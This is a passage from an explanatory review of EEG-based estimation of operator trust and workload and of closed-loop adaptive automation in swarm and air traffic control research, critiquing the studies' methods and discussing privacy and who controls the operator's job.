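The group had already looked for trust in EEG. In *EEG-Based Neural Correlates of Trust in Human-Autonomy Interaction* (Wang, Hussein and colleagues, 2018), ten people played an investment game with artificial agents that differed in trustworthiness. Willoughby (2017), who used the game to study trust between people, says players can entrust money to a partner in the hope that the partner will reciprocate. In the usual version, the experimenter multiplies whatever the player sends, and the partner decides how much to give back.

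Wang and colleagues calculated three kinds of feature from the EEG. The first came from an autoregressive model, which predicts each voltage from the ones just before it:

xₜ = φ₁xₜ₋₁ + φ₂xₜ₋₂ + … + φₚxₜ₋ₚ + eₜ

The φ coefficients describe how the signal depends on its recent past. The second feature, sample entropy, measures how irregular the signal is. A computer counts the pairs of short stretches that look alike (B), then counts how many still look alike when each stretch is one sample longer (A). Sample entropy is −ln(A/B). If 80 of 100 pairs still match, it is 0.22, and if only 20 do, it is 1.61. The third feature is spectral power, the same kind of measure the group used for workload.

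The researchers related these features to trust with a mixed model. A simple version is

trust = β₀ + β₁ × feature + uᵢ + error,

where uᵢ is a separate adjustment for each person. This lets the analysis use many observations from each player without confusing a change in trust with a stable difference between people, which was a risk in the group's 2014 study of controllers. Features from certain electrodes correlated significantly with trust (p < 0.05), mainly at the front of the head and at the back, over the visual areas.

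The game makes it hard to attribute these correlations to trust. A trustworthy agent also pays better, so the EEG may reflect reward. It may also reflect surprise when an agent suddenly keeps the money. Players may look longer at the screen when they are unsure of an agent, which could explain the result at the back of the head, and eye movements may have caused the signal at the front. Adding a lottery with the same odds and payouts as the agents could separate trust from reward and surprise. If the EEG looked the same in the lottery, where there is no partner to trust, it would be responding to the money.

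The number of tests also matters. A 14-electrode headset like the one in the drone experiment would allow 42 tests with three features per electrode, one of each kind. About two of those tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone unless the researchers corrected for multiple testing.

Wang and colleagues present their work as a step towards assessing trust in real time. A system that does this has to estimate a person's trust from new data, accurately enough for the estimate to be acted on. A significant correlation only indicates that a relationship probably exists in the group. The relationship can be far too weak to estimate one operator's trust at one moment, and ten people are too few to show how much it varies between operators.

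The group does not appear to have run another trust experiment since 2020. UNSW's profile page *Dr Aya Hussein* lists no later paper whose title suggests one. *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture*, a 2021 paper by Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues, including Hussein and Abbass, proposes definitions and a design but reports no experiment. An undated notice from UNSW's *School of Engineering & IT* offers a doctoral project with Abbass that would use EEG to estimate how trustworthy a human is while controlling a swarm, rather than how much the human trusts the swarm.

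### Trust in the swarm, or the sight of the swarm?

Orozco and Artemiadis, in *Extracting Human Levels of Trust in Human-Swarm Interaction using EEG signals*, applied the idea to swarms and got much higher accuracy. Six of the seven participants provided usable data. Each person watched 15 trials in which a swarm of discs on a screen had 25 seconds to reach a target, and thought about whether the swarm could do it. The green swarm spread out and never reached the target, while the red and blue swarms moved differently but always reached it.

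The researchers labelled every green trial "low trust" and every red or blue trial "high trust". These labels were reasonable, because participants said afterwards that they had trusted the red and blue swarms and distrusted the green one. An algorithm trained separately on each person's EEG classified 89 of the 90 trials correctly. A single algorithm for everyone, using only six features that several participants shared, classified 79 correctly. Always answering "high trust" would have been correct on 60.

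But the labels also matched the swarm's colour, its movement and whether it succeeded. The researchers also used the algorithm to identify all three swarms, and it was correct in 53 of the 60 red and blue trials. People trusted both of those swarms, so the algorithm must have used something other than high or low trust to tell them apart, such as colour or motion. It could have used the same information to recognise the green swarm.

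Orozco and Artemiadis argue that their signals reflect trust because the signals came from the same frontal and occipital regions that Wang and colleagues had found. That agreement is weak support if what people were looking at affected both experiments. Orozco and Artemiadis also chose the six shared features using all six participants and then tested them on the same people, so the score of 79 out of 90 doesn't show how well the method would work on someone new.

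### Following trust from moment to moment

In more recent experiments, researchers ask people about their trust repeatedly during the task and train a model to reproduce their answers. This is an improvement because two people can watch the same machine and rate their trust in it differently.

*An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference* (Bales, Hayman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which ten students supervised a simulated robot arm that placed coloured cubes on a rack aboard the International Space Station. The arm's accuracy switched between 90% and 30%, and participants moved a slider to report their trust whenever they wanted. To estimate trust from EEG, the researchers compared ordinary band power with measures of how closely the rhythms at different electrodes kept in step. The measures of synchrony gave smaller errors in 58 of 70 comparisons.

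The size of the improvement is doubtful. One participant's error fell by 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the band-power model must have been off by more than that, which is worse than guessing 0.5 every time. The models used 30 features each, and some participants gave as few as 66 trust reports, so some models probably fitted noise. Bales and colleagues also chose their test reports at random from the whole session, which raises the same concern about neighbouring EEG data as in the workload experiment. The four participants whose predictions improved least with the new measures were among the five whose reported trust changed fastest, and fast changes are what a real-time system most needs to detect.

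Two linked teams in Colorado and California used a longer task. Participants worked with software that looked for troop movements in satellite data, and could check its decisions. On each of four days they used a different version of the software, with high or low reliability and either terse or natural language. For *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) collected 2,304 observations from 12 people. They modelled trust using EEG, heart, breathing, skin, eye and blood-oxygen measurements, button clicks and background questionnaires. The model's predictions accounted for about 64% of the variation in trust on trials not used to fit it (Q² = 0.64).

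That is a good result, but it doesn't show that physiology alone can predict trust. Clicks can reveal how often someone disagrees with the software. With only 12 people, questionnaire answers could also help a model identify each person and predict their usual level of trust.

Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026) estimated trust from EEG alone in *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*. Their ten participants rated their trust every 30 seconds. The model compresses 372 EEG features into two hidden numbers, from which it estimates trust. These numbers change gradually over time, which gives the model a memory, much as in the group's simulation. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.60 with people's ratings, compared with 0.49 for a simpler model with memory and 0.36 for one without. Its typical error was 0.123 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was not significantly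 better than the 0.128 of the simpler model with memory.

| Study | People | What counted as trust | Test data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orozco and Artemiadis | 6 | Which swarm was on screen | Other trials from the same people | 89 of 90 trials right |
| Bales and colleagues | 10 | Slider, moved at will | Other reports from the same person | Smaller error than band power in 58 of 70 comparisons |
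| Rindfuss and colleagues | 12 | Repeated ratings | Other trials from the same people | Q² = 0.64 |
| Qin and colleagues | 10 | Slider every 30 seconds | Other trials from the same people | Correlation of 0.60 |

None of these experiments tested a model on a person whose data it had not already used. In the satellite experiments, even the unseen trials may have been too similar to the training trials. Each version of the software was used on a different day, and Qin and colleagues trained their model on three trials from each day and tested it on the remaining one. A model could therefore learn to identify the day and predict that day's average trust, much as a workload classifier can learn to identify the run. Leaving a whole day out of training and testing the model on it would check for this.

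Qin and colleagues also ran their test after the experiment, using a smoothing method that draws on later EEG to improve each earlier estimate. A machine working alongside an operator would not have that later data. The researchers note that a version using only past data is possible, but they did not use it to obtain the 0.60. Their method also needed about two hours of recordings and ratings from each person before it could estimate that person's trust.

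## How would the measurements change what the machine does, and has this been shown to work?

An estimate of workload or trust is only useful to a machine that can act on it while the operator is still working. Engineers call such a system a closed loop, because the machine's action changes the operator's state, which the machine then measures again. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, built one for trainee air traffic controllers. It works like this:

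1. Nine electrodes record EEG, mostly from the front of the head. Software corrects for blinks and discards stretches that contain large artefacts.
2. Eight times a second, the software takes the latest two seconds of EEG and measures theta power at the front of the head and alpha power further back. It combines these features in a weighted sum, y = Σ wᵢfᵢ + b, and averages y over 30 seconds to get a workload index.
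3. If the index is above a threshold, the software classes the workload as high.
4. The radar display then changes. It hides aircraft that will not enter the controller's sector, shows only critical alerts, highlights the aircraft that is calling on the radio and makes collision warnings more conspicuous.
5. The EEG keeps arriving, and when the index drops below the threshold, the display returns to normal.

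Each controller's weights and threshold come from two three-minute runs before the test, one easy and one hard. The software distinguished the easy runs from the hard ones with an average accuracy of 75%. Each two-second window shares 94% of its signal with the next, so if the researchers split the windows at random, the true accuracy is probably lower, as in the drone experiment.

### Who decides when the machine should do more?

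This system only changes the display. A machine could also take over whole tasks, such as planning routes for a group of supply vehicles.

With fixed autonomy, the division of work never changes, even when it leaves the supervisor overloaded or bored. The supervisor may also lose skill over time.

If the supervisor instead decided when to hand over tasks, they would have to do so when they had the least time for it. Hussein and colleagues add that some people restrict the automation so tightly that they lose time, while others let it drift from what they intended. A supervisor who has watched the swarm succeed for an hour is also less likely to notice when it starts to fail.

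In adaptive autonomy, a software agent makes the decision. This saves the supervisor work but gives the software authority over the supervisor's job. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* describes a compromise in which the supervisor normally decides and the software steps in only under special circumstances, such as severe time pressure. Designers then have to decide how to combine the supervisor's preferences with the software's, and how to tell the supervisor about a change without confusing them.

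### A commander and an AI assistant

Abbass's group has published two designs for adaptive autonomy. The first, the Human Factors Operational Picture (H-FOP), was still in development when Ma-Wyatt and colleagues described it in 2018. It has two parts: a display that shows decision-makers people's mental states, and AI tools that analyse the sensor data and can change the operator's interface or surroundings.

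In the example of the supply vehicles, H-FOP estimates the supervisor's workload from EEG and eye tracking and shows it to the convoy commander. When the supervisor seems to be getting overloaded, a recommender system advises the commander either to add a second supervisor or to authorise an AI assistant. The commander authorises the assistant, and H-FOP sends it live estimates of the supervisor's state so that it can take on enough work to prevent overload without leaving the supervisor too little to do.

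Requiring the commander's approval means a false alarm doesn't automatically take work away from the supervisor. But it adds a delay, and the commander has to judge whether to accept a machine's recommendation. A busy commander might approve every request, just as a busy supervisor might accept every route. Once the commander has authorised the assistant, they no longer approve each change in the division of work.

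### What does the software need to track?

*Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming* presents the second design, a framework called MICAH, whose letters stand for the five things an adaptive agent has to track. The paper illustrates them with a drone pilot who guides a swarm of ground vehicles searching for earthquake victims.

| Part of MICAH | What the agent needs to know | Indicators in the example |
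|---|---|---|
| Mission | Whether the team is achieving its goal, and how efficiently | Rate of collecting victims; time per sub-task |
| Interaction | Whether the pilot's involvement helps | Change in performance after the pilot steps in |
| Complexity | Which parts of the job load the pilot | Requests for help from the swarm |
| Automation | How well the swarm copes alone | Stragglers; collisions |
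| Human | Whether the pilot is overloaded or underloaded | Cognitive workload |

Some indicators have formulas. One measures the effort that each vehicle demands:

interaction effort = neglect tolerance / (fan-out − 1)

Neglect tolerance is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable, and fan-out is the largest number of vehicles that one person can control effectively. If a vehicle can go 60 seconds without attention and a person can control five, each needs 60/4 = 15 seconds of attention per turn. A second formula multiplies this interaction time by a function of the number of vehicles. In the simplest case, six vehicles take 6 × 15 = 90 seconds. Each then waits 75 seconds for its next turn, which is longer than the 60 seconds it can go without attention.

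For mission progress, one measure tracks how much of a resource is left to collect:

Sᵢ(t + 1) = Sᵢ(t) − N × e

S is the amount left at location i, N is the number of robots close enough to collect it, and e is how much each removes per step. The formula for a robot's performance has two cases:

P = P_I(π, C, t_on, T_N) while the person is interacting with the robot

P = P_N(π, C, t_off) while the person is neglecting it

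π is the robot's level of autonomy and C is the complexity of the situation. t_on is the time since the current period of interaction began, t_off is the time since the current period of neglect began, and T_N is how long the person had neglected the robot beforehand. This shows what performance depends on but not the shape of either function, so engineers would have to measure both functions for each system. A swarm also needs time to settle after an instruction, so intervening again too soon can make things worse.

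In the earthquake example, the swarm plans its own paths until it enters a narrow corridor full of obstacles. The team starts collecting fewer victims, so the agent can detect a problem but not its cause. The agent infers from collisions and stragglers that the problem lies with the swarm, so it gives path planning to the pilot and displays more detail about individual vehicles, and performance improves. Once the vehicles are through the corridor, the pilot's workload exceeds the safe level, and the agent hands path planning back to the swarm.

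The collisions and the workload do not conflict here because the pilot becomes overloaded only after the difficult part is over. If the overload happened in the corridor, the collisions would be a reason for human control and the workload a reason to give the swarm control, and MICAH has no rule for choosing between them. Experts could write a rule for each combination of indicators, but even one indicator in each of the five categories, with three levels each, would give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The paper also suggests that the agent could learn by trial and error in simulated missions. Designers would then have to decide how much mission performance to give up for a lower workload.

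MICAH is a synthesis of earlier research, not a tested system. The paper proposes testing it by starting with a fixed division of work and adding one category of indicator at a time to see whether each improves performance. The group does not appear to have published this test, or any other closed-loop experiment, from 2023 to 2026.

### Was the 2014 air traffic control test a success?

The group ran a closed-loop experiment before it published either design. Ma-Wyatt and colleagues say that H-FOP builds on successful air traffic control research that used real-time indicators from controllers to make the overall system more efficient, and they cite two papers from 2014. One of these, by Abbass, Tang and colleagues, reported a live test. According to Aricò and colleagues, four expert controllers worked on a simulator for 50 minutes while a set of rules determined when to adapt it. The rules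 used traffic indicators and the ratio of theta to beta power across the scalp.

The controllers rated their own performance higher with adaptation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Measures of the task's complexity did not differ significantly either, so the experiment only weakly supports a claim about efficiency. Even if all four controllers had preferred adaptation, a simple test of how many preferred it would give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The experiment did show that the loop could run with working professionals.

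UNSW's news item *combining man and machine* covered the other paper, in the *Journal of Air Traffic Control*. The news item reported that researchers were still analysing data from the controllers to learn how machines might complement them.

The live test also compared ways of triggering adaptation. According to *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, controllers found the task less complex and thought they performed better when EEG alone triggered adaptation than when traffic complexity triggered it, with or without EEG. This goes against the group's argument for combining sources of data, but the opinions of four people are weak evidence either way.

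### Better evidence from Toulouse

Aricò and colleagues tested their system on twelve students finishing a three-year course at France's civil aviation school. Each student did two 15-minute scenarios, one with adaptation available and one without. Traffic was light for the first five minutes and heavy for the last five, and the researchers left the middle five out of their comparisons of the EEG index.

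| Comparison | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, heavy and light traffic | More in heavy traffic | 0.04 |
| EEG index in heavy traffic, with and without adaptation | Lower with adaptation | 0.04 |
| EEG index in light traffic, with and without adaptation | No significant difference | 0.95 |
| EEG index without adaptation, heavy and light traffic | Higher in heavy traffic | 0.03 |
| EEG index with adaptation, heavy and light traffic | No significant difference | 0.65 |
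| Reaction time | Faster with adaptation | 0.045 |
| NASA-TLX workload rating | Lower with adaptation, but not significantly | 0.068 |

Help came mostly when traffic was heavy, and the students worked faster, as they should if the loop works. But the evidence is weak, because with seven tests a standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.007, and none of the results comes close. The EEG index is also a questionable measure of success because it controlled the help. Hiding aircraft changes what a controller sees, which could change the EEG without reducing effort. Reaction time is more independent, but it measured how quickly students used menus and other controls, not how safely they separated aircraft.

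Even if the display changes helped, it isn't clear that the EEG did. The researchers compared adaptation with no adaptation, so a display that was always simpler might have worked just as well. A better control would give each student the same amount of help at times taken from another student's session. If EEG-based timing matters, students should do better with help timed to their own brain activity.

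Other groups have used different signals and tasks. Hussein and colleagues describe an experiment in which the engagement index switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control. The adaptive group performed better than the control groups and reported less workload. When they listened for unusual sounds as a second task, they also had a larger P300, a brain response to a notable event, which suggests they had more attention to spare. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* addresses boredom instead of overload, using a system that estimates controllers' vigilance from EEG and eye tracking and adjusts the level of automation accordingly.

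The evidence on robot teams is thinner. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance*, a 2020 review by Dehais and others, describes a search-and-rescue system that estimated a person's attention and used the estimate to adjust how much authority the person and the robots each had. *Adaptive Human-Swarm Interaction based on Workload Measurement using Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy*, by Abioye, Landowska and colleagues (2024), proposes a swarm interface that would respond to blood oxygen in the brain. They measured only one person, one of the researchers, who used two versions of a drone display. They saw a trend towards more activity in an area involved in working memory, but had not yet connected the measurement to the interface.

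### How the loop can go wrong

False alarms could be common even with a fairly accurate classifier. Suppose it correctly identifies 75% of overloaded periods and 75% of normal ones, and the operator is overloaded 10% of the time. In 1,000 periods, it would catch 75 of the 100 overloaded ones but also raise 225 false alarms, so three-quarters of its interventions would be unnecessary. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real overload. Hussein and colleagues cite work by Rusnock showing that the right threshold depends on the person and the task. In some tasks, raising it increased both workload and situation awareness, while in others it increased only workload.

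Help can also come too late. If workload jumps suddenly and the threshold is halfway between the old and new levels, a 30-second average takes 15 seconds to cross it. A person may then need up to seven seconds to understand a task they have just switched to, according to *Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming*. By then, a vehicle that was ten seconds from a danger zone when the workload jumped would already be inside it.

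Averaging over a shorter period would make the machine respond faster, but it might then keep switching help on and off. Help that works lowers the workload index, which turns off the help, which raises the index again. One remedy is to use two thresholds, for example turning help on above 0.6 and off below 0.4, although help then sometimes stays on after the operator has stopped needing it.

Brain signals also change from day to day. In *A Low-complexity Brain-computer Interface for High-complexity Robot Swarm Control* (2022), one person steered a virtual swarm by imagining movements, and retrained the EEG classifier on each of seven days. On one day, the classifier's feedback seemed to deteriorate halfway through, so the person added more training. The researchers excluded an eighth day, when the person gave up after three trials in which 53% of the EEG inputs were wrong. The person could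 tell they had lost control because they were giving deliberate commands, but an operator would have no such warning that a workload estimate had stopped working. Recalibrating for each person would help, but Abioye and colleagues say that collecting the necessary data is often impractical outside the laboratory.

Even well-timed help can add work. If the machine takes over a demanding, fast-changing task, the operator has to catch up when it hands the task back, which may cancel the benefit. If it takes over a task it does badly, the operator may stop trusting it and refuse help later.

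The group has some reassuring evidence about handovers. In a simulation that Ma-Wyatt and colleagues reported in 2018, participants looked for UN food bags while either supervising a robotic vehicle or driving it remotely. They found more bags when supervising, and did better around handovers between the two modes than at other times. They also found more bags along the vehicle's path, where people naturally look, than away from it. Handovers may have made people more alert, or may have happened where bags were easier to spot. The paper gives no sample size or effect sizes. Participants reported low to moderate workload, so the result may not apply to an overloaded operator who suddenly has to take control.

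### Who controls the operator's data and job?

A machine that adapts to workload has to monitor the operator's brain throughout a shift. *Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming* notes that EEG recordings can also identify individuals with high accuracy, and proposes a profile that combines the operator's identity with their workload, fatigue, attention and possibly motivation. H-FOP would show some of this information to a commander. Sharing it could get an overloaded supervisor help sooner, but it could also count against them in a performance review unless rules prevented that. Even researchers have difficulty getting brain data, and Abioye and colleagues used one of their own team because privacy made ethics approval complicated.

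An operator could agree to monitoring and still object to losing control. In 2015, Abbass and colleagues defined responsible autonomy as delegating a task to an agent that is able to do it and free to accept or reject it. This applies to humans as well as machines. A supervisor does not have this freedom if they cannot refuse a difficult task that software hands back.

UNSW's *Can I Trust You, asked the AI* advertises a doctoral project that would extend monitoring to operators' trustworthiness. Workload researchers can make a task harder and check whether the signal changes. There is no equally simple way to make someone less trustworthy, so researchers would need a substitute such as the person's error rate. A tired but conscientious operator could then get the same score as a careless one. Scoring mistakes would also be hard to discover if the machine took control away from operators with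 low scores, because nobody could observe what those operators would have done.
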